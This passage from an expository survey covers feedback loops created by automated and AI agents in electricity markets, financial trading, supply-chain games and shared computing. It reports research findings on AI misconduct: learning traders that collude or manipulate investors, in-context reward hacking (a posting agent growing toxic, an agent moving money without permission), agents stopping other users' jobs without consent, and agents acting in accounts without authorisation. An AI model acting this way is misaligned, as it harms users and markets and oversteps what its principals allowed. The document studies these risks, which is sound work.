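An operator who uses a demand forecast to set the price also changes the demand, so correcting the forecast works like retraining in the one-number example. Suppose the price in euros equals the forecast in gigawatts, and demand in gigawatts is 90 minus 0.8 times the price. A forecast of 60 gigawatts produces demand of 42 gigawatts, so it looks 18 gigawatts too high even if it was based on accurate records. With repeated corrections, the forecast settles at 50 gigawatts.

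Roozbehani and colleagues simulated forecasts that combined several past levels of demand and found that the longer history had limited benefit. Once the ratio of sensitivities exceeded about 1.05, none of these forecasts stabilised the market from every starting point. Some stabilised it at ratios up to about 3, but only when it started near its balance.

A better approach is to forecast how much people will use at each price. Saez-Gallego and Morales (2016), in *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization*, treated a group of buildings as one customer who buys each additional block of electricity only if it is worth more than it costs. Their method uses records of prices and consumption to infer what each block is worth to the group and the least and most the group will use. These estimates can change with the weather and the time of day.

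The method was tested on 100 simulated buildings whose heat pumps choose when to run according to the price. When room temperatures could vary within a band of 2°C, the method's hourly forecasts had 32% less error than those of a standard time-series model. When the buildings had to keep to an exact temperature, they could hardly respond to prices, and the two methods performed about equally well.

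The method assumes that the forecaster already knows the coming hour's price, and the simulated buildings never influenced that price. To set a price with such a model, an operator would have to predict demand at many possible prices and choose the price at which producers would supply exactly the predicted demand. In the example above, an operator who knows the formula for demand can calculate the 50 gigawatts directly. But the formula may become outdated as people buy more batteries or replace the software that controls them.

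### Controllers that learn

All these simulations model electricity users as optimisers or fixed rules, not advanced AI. In the model by Han and colleagues, a battery controller compares two numbers. Hirth's vehicle programs solve an optimisation problem with perfect knowledge of a month's prices, and the consumers in the volatility model follow a demand formula. None learns from experience, so none can discover that many users tend to draw power in the same cheap hour.

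Researchers have begun to simulate controllers that learn, but they often leave out the effect of demand on prices or give the controllers a shared goal. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus for Separable Dynamics* (2026) uses trial and error to train a controller for each building in a district to cut energy costs while keeping the district's average grid use below a shared limit. The prices come from a dataset, and a limit on average use does not by itself prevent a short peak.

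In *Optimization without Future Compromises* (2025), simulated consumers learn to choose between 12-hour plans for using electricity. A combined measure of uneven total demand and the inconvenience to all consumers of shifting it was about 36% lower than with a standard method for training several learning programs together. This shows that learning programs can coordinate when their designers reward them for smoothing total demand, a reward that a program lacks if it only minimises its owner's bill.

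The seller can also learn. Hirth's review includes a 2026 study by Qu, Aldaadi and Verbič, who used deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method based on neural networks, to set the prices at which a profit-seeking company sells electricity to 1,000 electric vehicles. When 30% of the vehicles responded to prices, the night peak was about 25% lower than the evening peak that uncontrolled charging would cause. When half responded, it was about 25% higher than that evening peak, or 55% higher if the cars could also sell electricity back. The wholesale price the company paid was fixed, so these peaks may be too high for the same reason as those in most earlier studies.

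*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) examines learning programs in a market where the price depends on total demand. It notes that conventional game theory can identify the possible equilibria but cannot by itself determine which one the programs will reach. It also warns that some approaches may only move the peak in demand to another hour.

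## Simulated markets and the warnings of central banks

In the electricity simulations, a higher price discourages buying, which limits the peak, but in financial markets a price change can reinforce itself. When a share price falls, some investors have to sell to keep their losses within a limit, and their sales push the price lower. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, which is risk created by the reactions of those inside a system rather than by an outside shock. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the movement, and because they all did so at the same time, they made it worse.

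Suppose five funds own the same share, which opens the day at $100. Each fund has a risk limit somewhat below $100 and must sell its whole holding if the price drops below it. Each sale lowers the price by $2.50. Then bad news lowers the price by $4.

| Event | Limit breached | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | none yet | $96.00 |
| Fund 1 sells | $97 | $93.50 |
| Fund 2 sells | $95 | $91.00 |
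| Fund 3 sells | $93 | $88.50 |
| Fund 4 sells | $91 | $86.00 |
| Fund 5 sells | $89 | $83.50 |

The news alone would have lowered the price by $4, but the price fell by $16.50. If the news had lowered it by only $2, no fund would have sold and the price would have stayed at $98.

### What a calm market hides

A risk model estimated in calm times underestimates this danger. Suppose the funds' analysts have records of several quiet years, in which the price typically moved by 1% a day and never fell by more than 3%. If they fit a bell curve to these records, a one-day fall of more than 15% has practically no chance of happening. But any news that lowers the price by more than 3% makes all five funds sell, and under the same curve such news has a chance of about 0.13% a day, or about once in three years. The analysts have correctly estimated how often such news arrives, but their records don't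 include a day on which the funds had to sell.

Comparing traders' positions may not reveal the risk that they will suffer large losses together. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which several firms trained trading agents on similar data with similar goals. The risk of large joint losses rose from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress, while the correlation between the agents' positions stayed about the same. The agents had learned slightly different rules, but under stress a common signal outweighed those differences.

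A supervisor also cannot find the problem by checking each trader separately. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows mathematically that traders who each pass an audit can be fragile as a group if they react to the same factors. Because their errors share a cause, they add up instead of mostly cancelling out as independent errors would.

### A simulated market with AI wealth managers

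The most detailed simulation of this risk for AI agents is in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), by the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli. Kohli modelled clients who entrust their savings to AI agents built on a few language models. He compares this arrangement to the stock market before the crash of October 1987, when investors had put $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold shares as prices fell.

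The simulated market has 20 shares, whose returns come from real US share prices between 1990 and 2022. Each client's agent assesses the shares and chooses a portfolio. Clients ask for new advice mainly after large price moves, but the agent runs an automatic risk check every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% of agents cut their holdings by half once the client has lost more than 15%. The agents' trades move the prices, which feed into the next day's risk checks.

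These agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli used measurements of real models only to set how similar the agents' views are. The main measure of danger is the five-day drop in the whole market, caused by the agents' own trading, that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

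The agents' effect barely showed in ordinary statistics. Annual volatility was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who monitored only volatility would have missed the effect.

Speed made a large difference. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered days. The rare fall was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the AI agents, though these estimates are rough. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82, with a margin of error of 0.79.

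### How alike the agents are

Having many agents in a market offers less protection when they rely on the same or similar language models. In Kohli's model, 40% of the variation in an agent's view of a share comes from the client's own circumstances and 60% from the language model. Nearly half of the language model's part is common to all language models, whichever company made them. The views of two clients' agents therefore have a correlation of 0.60 if they use the same language model, and still 0.29 if they use different ones.

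One company accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide in September 2026. With market shares like these, two random clients have a 66% chance of using the same model, so the average correlation between clients' views is about 0.49. Averaging the views of a million such clients cuts the variance only to 49% of a single client's, about the same as averaging the views of two independent investors. If every client used a different company's model, the average would still be equivalent to that of only about 3.5 independent investors. Adding more clients or companies can't reduce the variance any further, because the models share errors.

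Tests of real language models provide some evidence for such a floor. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared 21 pairs of models in a simulated market on the part of their trading that did not correct the gap between a share's price and its true value. This part was more similar in pairs of more capable models. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. The sample is small, however, and each model appears in several pairs. The result also may not hold for models given different instructions and private data.

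### Selling at the same time

Kohli also calculated how much simultaneous selling can multiply a price fall. Suppose after every 1% fall, the agents sell enough to lower the price by another 0.5%. Those sales lead to a further fall of 0.25%, then 0.125%, and the total approaches 2%. If each fall causes a further fall *k* times as large, the total is 1/(1 − *k*) times the first fall. At *k* = 0.8 the market falls five times as far as the news justified, and at 0.95 it falls 20 times as far. At 1 or above, the fall has no limit, just as the forecasts in the one-number retraining example diverge once *s* reaches 1.

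*k* is proportional to the agents' share of the market, so if it is 0.5 when they manage 10%, it reaches the critical value of 1 when they manage 20%. A trial with few agents would show little sign of this, as with the small trials of real-time electricity pricing.

However, this calculation assumes that selling twice as much lowers the price twice as much. Kohli's full simulation uses a rule based on studies of real trading, in which selling four times as much lowers the price only twice as much. Each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, so spirals die out and there is no critical share within the range Kohli studied.

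The spiral itself contributed little to the damage. In one test, Kohli restored the proportional effect and gave every agent an automatic selling rule. The rare fall grew to 10.5% when the agents managed 20% of the market, but the estimated *k* was only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage seems to come from many agents reacting to the same signal at once, as the batteries do in Han and colleagues' simulation.

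Kohli then replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they reduced the maximum fall by 1.5 points because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

### Which countermeasures worked

Kohli tested each countermeasure on the same simulated clients and price histories, with agents managing 5% of the market:

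| Countermeasure | Change in the rare fall | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI companies instead of one dominant one | 0% | 5 |
| Views that depend twice as much on the client's circumstances | +6% | 3 |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% | 4 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | 6 |
| Trades spread over ten days | −36% | 10 |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% | 6 |
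| A cap on the agents' total trading | −35% | 4 |
| Five-day trades, different risk settings and the cap together | −63% | 4 |

Using more AI companies didn't help because an agent's views mostly move money between shares. An agent with a favourable view of one company buys its shares and sells another's, which can distort both prices but hardly affects the market as a whole. The market falls when automatic risk checks make agents cut all their holdings at once. Random changes to the agents' views made things worse by causing far more trading.

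The best remedy also depended on the selling rule. For agents that sell when volatility rises, different settings reduced the rare fall by 65%, while slower trading reduced it by only 19%. For agents that sell after large losses, slower trading reduced it by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect.

This appears to contradict *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which argues that using different models provides protection, while adding more trading agents built on the same model does not. But that paper is discussing an attack that reaches every copy of a model, for example through a poisoned data feed. Kohli found much the same when testing a false signal. The market fell by 1.05% when the signal affected the model used by 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected a model used by 10%. If the signal reached every model, the market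 fell by about 1.2% however many companies there were. Using different models therefore helps against a fault in one of them, but not against a selling rule they all share.

The combined countermeasure reduced the rare fall by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, and Kohli found no measurable cost to clients. All of these tests represent other investors only as a formula for how far a sale moves the price, so they leave out anyone who would notice that shares have become cheap and buy them. Hirth showed how much such an omission can matter in electricity markets. In financial markets, other traders could also deepen the fall, since Kohli notes that some might sell ahead of the agents.

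### Traders that learn to collude and manipulate

Learning programs, unlike fixed rules, can learn that their actions move the price and exploit this. Economists first studied the problem in shop pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. Each program estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge in every situation, and updates its estimates after each round.

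The programs could not communicate and had not been instructed to cooperate, but after hundreds of thousands of rounds they had settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting in a way that made it unprofitable. Economists have since looked for similar behaviour in the prices charged by petrol stations.

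*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applies this idea to share trading. Its simulated traders have some information about a share's true value. If they all trade heavily on this information, the price quickly moves to that value and their profits disappear, so they earn more if they all hold back and the price stays wrong for longer.

The programs learned to hold back in two ways. In some markets, they punished one another with heavy trading when the price suggested that one of them had stopped holding back. In others, they held back without any such threat. A program that had bad luck when it traded heavily wrongly rated heavy trading as a poor strategy and never tried it again, much like the programs that get stuck on a wrong estimate in Keskin and Zeevi's simulation. Because every program made the same mistake, they all profited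 from it. Prices then carried less information, which harms anyone who relies on them.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by Dou and Goldstein on how well-informed AI traders that can plan ahead could also coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. Suppose a share is worth $100. The AI traders buy it until the price reaches $102, paying $101 on average. Other investors notice the rise and push the price to $106. The AI traders sell to them at an average of $105, making $4 a share, and the price later falls back to $100.

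This is steering, because the traders earn their reward by changing the price rather than by learning more about the company. Better-informed traders therefore do not always make prices more accurate. In the example, the AI traders know exactly what the share is worth and still start a bubble. The scheme requires them to hold off selling, since a trader who sells too early ends the rise for everyone else.

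According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, programs can learn such strategies without any agreement, communication or intent. That is a problem for regulators, who usually look for evidence of an agreement when they investigate collusion. It is less clear how often this would happen outside a simulation. Q-learning programs need very many rounds against the same few rivals under unchanging rules, and real markets rarely offer those conditions. A language model trained on text about market manipulation might need far fewer rounds, but the Q-learning results don't show whether it would.

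### Could AI traders calm a market?

An AI trader can also act as a balancing loop by buying when others are forced to sell. In the example with five funds, suppose such traders buy most of the first fund's shares, so that its sale lowers the price by only $0.50. The price then stops at $95.50, above the second fund's limit of $95, so the other four funds keep their shares. This small amount of well-timed buying prevents a further fall of $12.

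AI traders may also be less likely than people to follow a crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a classic laboratory test in which each trader has a private clue about a share's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues than people do. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to follow others when that was rational.

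This is consistent with the finding that capable models make similar errors. Herding means copying other traders, but two agents that never observe each other's trades can still sell at the same moment because they use the same kind of model and receive the same news. A test of herding would not detect that, and a market with less herding could still have more simultaneous selling.

AI buyers may also withdraw in a crisis. Supplying liquidity, or being ready to buy from anyone who wants to sell, is both most useful and riskiest when prices are falling fast. An agent with a loss limit may stop buying at that point, as some automated traders did in the Flash Crash of 2010. Whether AI traders calm a market therefore depends partly on the limits their owners set, and a test in a calm market would not show how they behave once they reach those limits.

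### What central bankers have warned about

Several central bankers warned about AI trading in 2026. Their warnings are expert judgement, which is weaker evidence than a simulation in that it is harder to check. Anyone can rerun Kohli's published code and change its assumptions, but a speech rarely shows how the speaker weighed the evidence. However, central bankers can question firms and see confidential data that researchers lack.

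Central banks' most common concern is that agents will react alike. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She added that this is more likely if the agents' objectives drift from the original ones. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point in a speech in November. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr was concerned that if traders use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, those models could share a flaw or receive the same manipulated inputs.

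Barr also warned that AI agents managing people's savings might notice signs of trouble at a bank and automatically withdraw deposits before the bank or its regulators can respond. This would make the banking system more tightly coupled, since many customers are now slow to move their money. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, has the same concern. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thinks such problems could arise even if every agent works as intended.

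Barr also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the possibility of collusion in a May 2024 speech (covered in Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later he warned again of collusion, and also of threats to liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

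The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier describes a different problem, "asymmetric understanding", in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers. AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. Prices would then become harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage in dealing with the market. Brunnermeier calls his policy analysis speculative and expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the risks.

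The central banks offer little data with these warnings, and most of it shows that AI agents don't yet trade much by themselves. Breeden said that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Barr said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. The Financial Policy Committee also considers the use of AI agents in critical financial functions to be limited.

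Business Quarter reports that 80% of firms answering the full version of a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled. It also reports that 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Many firms evidently use several kinds. These figures measure how much freedom firms give agents, but they are not specific to trading and don't show how similarly the agents would trade.

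In a Federal Reserve survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system. According to Reuters, they pointed to cyberattacks, complex borrowing by AI companies and a possible slump in AI profits. None of these concerns is about trading agents that react alike, so the 87% figure could easily mislead readers about that risk.

The warnings therefore rest on what is known about older kinds of automated selling, not on experience of AI agents causing a crash. That is reasonable grounds for testing the danger in advance, but similar warnings from several central banks don't independently confirm it, because the banks work together on these questions and read the same research. The Bank of England has started to look for evidence of its own. In Project Logos, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate markets in which AI agents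 act as portfolio managers, to find out which features of the agents' design cause herding.

### Proposals to halt trading

Breeden suggested in a speech that regulators might need market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. Seers (2026) describes the speech as a possible shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. US stock exchanges already have circuit breakers that pause all trading when the market falls by 7%. A halt gives people time to find out what is wrong, which they otherwise lack in a tightly coupled market.

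Brunnermeier considers circuit breakers and kill switches partly an illusion if people can't understand the agents. Agents that learn how people respond could presumably also learn when regulators will halt trading, and sell just before. A halt also stops buyers who might have steadied the price. Brunnermeier would rather divide finance into separate markets, so that if AI agents disrupt one, people can still trade in another.

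Kohli's cap is milder. When the agents' combined trading exceeds 20% of a day's normal volume, the cap limits it to 10%, while everyone else continues to trade. The cap was in force on 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with slower trades and different risk settings.

To apply the cap, a regulator would need to know the agents' total trading across all firms. Kohli proposes that firms add up their clients' trades in encrypted form and include random noise, so that the regulator sees the total but no individual's trades. In the simulation, this worked as well as exact figures when there were 10 million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many days when it wasn't needed.

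A regulator would also have to know which orders come from AI agents. According to EconoTimes, Barr said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation. A cap or kill switch would not work on agents that banks and brokers cannot identify.

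## Experiments with people, buildings and AI agents

The people, buildings and AI agents in an experiment react for themselves, unlike simulated traders and batteries. A well-known example is the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship what their customer ordered, if they have it, and then order from the next company up the chain. They pay for unsold stock and pay more for unfilled orders. The players cannot talk to one another, only the retailer sees what consumers buy, and deliveries take weeks.

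The delay makes the game hard. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) compares the typical mistake to that of a hungry diner who, still waiting for the first dinner, orders another every time the waiter passes.

Suppose a shop sells 4 cases a week, deliveries take four weeks, and the stock is 4 cases below target. An owner who keeps track of deliveries on the way orders 8 cases once and then goes back to 4. An owner who looks only at the shelf orders 8 cases four weeks in a row, because the shelf gets no fuller until the first large delivery arrives. This second owner has 12 cases too many by week 8 and orders nothing from week 6 to week 11. Stock then falls below target again, and by week 15 the owner is ordering 16 cases a week, although customers have bought 4 a week throughout.

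This is a balancing loop that overshoots. Most of Sterman's players didn't recognise it as a loop and blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused.

### The bullwhip effect

If the supplier makes the same mistake with the shop's orders, its own orders swing even more. When swings grow like this from one company to the next, it is called the bullwhip effect. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulates it with a rule based on Sterman's players, who on average took account of only 34% of the goods they had ordered but not yet received. The variance of the retailer's orders was 0.75 times that of consumer demand. The ratio rose to 1.3 at the wholesaler, 2.5 at the next company and 3.8 at the factory.

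The effect also occurs in real supply chains. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that orders for nappies from Procter & Gamble's distributors varied more than changes in consumer demand could explain. Hewlett-Packard saw the same pattern in printer orders, and even larger swings in orders for the chips inside the printers.

Lee and colleagues argue that sensible managers can cause these swings too. If half of any change in demand usually lasts into the next week, a retailer whose sales have just risen by 10 cases should expect higher sales for a while. Under their formula, the retailer should order about 19 more cases than before if there is a three-week delay, and 15 more if there is none. The supplier sees the increase in orders but not the smaller increase in sales. Orders also swing when companies group them into large batches, when buyers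 stock up during price promotions, and when buyers exaggerate their needs because they expect a shortage.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed these causes from the game and told all the players how demand was distributed. The bullwhip effect remained, so errors of judgement must contribute to it. Lee and colleagues' explanation still matters for real companies, where the causes removed from the game are present. It implies that training managers to avoid errors would not be enough, and that suppliers need to see actual sales.

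Fu and Gonzalez found that players did significantly better after repeated practice, so people would probably do better in the long run, at least within the game, than a single round suggests.

### Language models as stock managers

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to copies of a language model. They ran the 25-week game 30 times per model with the same consumer demand and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. Costs were about a third lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini, and about three quarters lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. With models of the previous generation, costs had been roughly twice the students'.

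The averages hide large differences between runs:

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Typical variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A model may order slightly different amounts in two identical situations, and the difference grows as it passes up the supply chain and from week to week. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when consumers bought exactly 4 units every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. This should have steadied the orders if the problem were only randomness, so Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy.

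A simple budget cap prevented some of the panic buying and cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Training on simulated games worked better (last row), but that model had learned from the experience of all four companies. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each company on its own costs alone, the extreme orders persisted. This is a problem for real supply chains, where each company usually controls only its own software and sees only its own accounts.

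Joo and colleagues tested newer and larger models in a similar chain, with a port between the factory and an importer. In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than consumer demand at every stage, so the classic bullwhip effect disappeared. All four also had lower costs than the rule based on human players, but higher costs than a simple formula that orders enough each day to bring the stock, including goods in transit, back to a fixed level.

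The main test was a typhoon warning. On day 11, the agents learned that the port had a 50% chance of closing for three days, starting on day 17. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%, and on day 16 they learned whether the port would close. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer could prepare only on days 11 and 12.

A three-day closure would delay 12 units, so the expected shortage under the first warning is 6. The cheapest response among the formulas Joo and colleagues tried was for the importer to order about half of that, and for everyone else to do nothing. This saved a little money on average. The language models lost money:

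| Model | Extra cost over the formula in normal weather | Share of goods in transit taken into account | Cost added by the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 69–90% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 47–80% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 52–84% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | at most 27% | 169 |

For comparison, a closure without warning cost the formula 55. The results for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, because each model faced only ten patterns of demand, but Opus and Sonnet lost money on all ten.

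Sonnet's case shows how a warning can create a shortage. Its wholesaler, which doesn't depend directly on the port, stocked up anyway and drained the importer's stock. The importer kept ordering while the port was closed, although nothing could get through. After the port reopened, it could handle only slightly more than normal traffic, and the importer's unfilled orders reached three times what they were in the case without a warning. A forecast can change how much damage a typhoon does, though not the typhoon itself, and even a false alarm does harm if everyone prepares for it.

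The link between ignoring goods in transit and losing money is plausible, but the evidence comes from four models, which Joo and colleagues set to reason only briefly. They suggest adding up the stock, unfilled orders and goods in transit for the agents, which would test the explanation directly.

The beer game is easier than running a shop in one respect, because its records show all demand. An unfilled order stays on the books until someone ships the goods, whereas a shop's sales log omits demand the shop couldn't meet. Also, no one retrained these agents during the game on records of their own decisions. A supply chain that performs well for 40 days with one product could therefore still decline slowly, like the warehouse that learns from its own sales.

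### Heat pumps that restart together

The best field evidence here on synchronised demand comes from much simpler controllers. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (Müller and Jansen, 2018) describes a trial in more than 300 inhabited buildings on the Danish island of Bornholm. The control program could block a heat pump from running but could not start one. When the block ended, the building's own thermostat took over again.

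While the pumps are off, the houses cool. If a house takes two hours to cool from its upper temperature limit to its lower one, a one-hour ban that begins at a random moment has a 50% chance of leaving it below the lower limit. When the ban ends, the pumps in all the houses that have become too cold start at the same time, and total demand rises above its usual level. Engineers call this a rebound.

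In one test, Müller and Jansen switched off the pumps of 74 buildings for an hour and released them all at noon. Demand rebounded to 64.8 kilowatts above normal. In a second test with the same buildings, they spread the releases over up to 45 minutes, according to how long each house could go without heating, and the rebound stayed below 32.6 kilowatts. The method works because houses cool at different rates, so it would spread the releases less well in a street of identical homes.

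This compares two runs, so differences in weather or household habits may account for part of the improvement. But the mechanism is well understood, and a larger test with 141 buildings produced a similar rebound of 128.1 kilowatts after a simultaneous release.

Across all the experiments, predictions had a typical error of 6.7% for the fall in demand and 22.9% for the height of the rebound. The fall depends mainly on how many pumps are running, whereas the rebound depends on how many restart at the same moment, which is harder to predict. About 12% of the pumps didn't respond to commands at all, so operators have to plan for this.

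The Bornholm experiment can't show what would happen on a national grid. A few hundred buildings use too little power to move the wholesale price, so the experiment leaves out the balancing loop that spread out the charging in Hirth's simulations. It also had a single operator, which decided when every pump could restart. If ten companies each controlled a share of the homes, each could stagger its own pumps and still restart most of them in the same quarter of an hour as the others.

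### Programs that change what they predict

Heat pumps and ordering agents are meant to change their surroundings, but a program meant only to predict can also learn to influence what it predicts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines this with the example of an article recommender that its makers judge by how well it predicts clicks. Such a program can score better by making users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive "hidden" as long as the program behaves as if that option didn't exist.

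In rough outline, their test offers a program two actions. One earns a point now, while the other earns nothing now but makes the next round worth two points more. A program trained to maximise only its score in the current round should always take the point. But programs could start choosing the other action when the researchers added a second layer of training, which ran several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. That layer compared scores over many rounds, so it favoured programs that had made their own later rounds worth more. The effect weakened when the researchers moved programs between environments, so that each one inherited a situation another had created.

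Owners can add such a layer without realising it. For example, a warehouse might try several versions of its ordering program for a month each and keep the one whose forecasts best match recorded sales. The winner could be a version that always forecasts and stocks too little, because the warehouse sells out every day and recorded sales match the forecast. This can happen even if nobody designed the program to plan ahead.

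Language models can do something similar without retraining, because the results of their earlier actions return to them as text. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, had models write social media posts in a simulation, compare how much attention different versions received, and revise them. Over several rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another simulation, an agent without enough money in an account to pay a bill could respond by moving money from a different account without permission. Repeated feedback triggered the behaviour, so testing only a single answer would miss it.

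### Agents that share a resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that agents built on 2026 models can also raise a score at other people's expense when several users' agents share a limited resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent run a queue of jobs overnight. The jobs needed more computing than the researchers' shared budget allowed, so some had to wait or go undone.

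Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did it. Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who trained agents on the group's score alone might teach them to interfere more. This is weaker evidence of steering than Krueger and colleagues' test, because the agents had tools for stopping jobs and some jobs probably should have been stopped. The results also depend on a language model's judgements of whether there had been consent, which the researchers didn't check against people's judgements.

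The main comparison was between a team, in which each user had their own agent, and a single agent that served everyone. In the computing task with Opus 5, the single agent reached 64% of the best achievable value, teams whose agents could message each other reached 30%, and teams without messages reached 7%. With Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Many of the agents that shared a budget did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, but only 10% of those in teams of sixteen did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 82% in the smaller teams and 25% in the larger ones. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

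Agents failed for different reasons in a simulated clinic with a full calendar, where they tried to find appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent handled 93% of cases successfully, while a team handled only 57%. Missing information was not always the cause, since in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed under these conditions, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Their success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, when they were told not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call.

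In a third setting, agents placed group orders for food or lodging, and one user had a special request. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order, another agent sent the request to the agent that completed the order. But that agent had the message when it placed the order in only 47–67% of those runs. This is a small case of tight coupling, because the order could go through before the request arrived.

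Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders to test remedies. Allowing only a lead agent to complete the order made almost no difference, although lead agents had helped a lot with the computing budget. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 47% of reruns, compared with 46% without any change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. A remedy that works in one shared system may therefore be useless in another, and engineers need to find out where coordination fails before choosing one.

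Giving agents different information can also help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents could finish eight jobs only if at least six agents requested one resource and at least two requested another. Giving each member of a group a different number hardly changed the total requests for the first resource. But it led members of the same group to make different choices, and nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs. Spreading out the heat pumps' restarts works in much the same way, by changing when each pump restarts without changing how much heat the houses need.

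### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can neglect a shared system even when they all work for the same employer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

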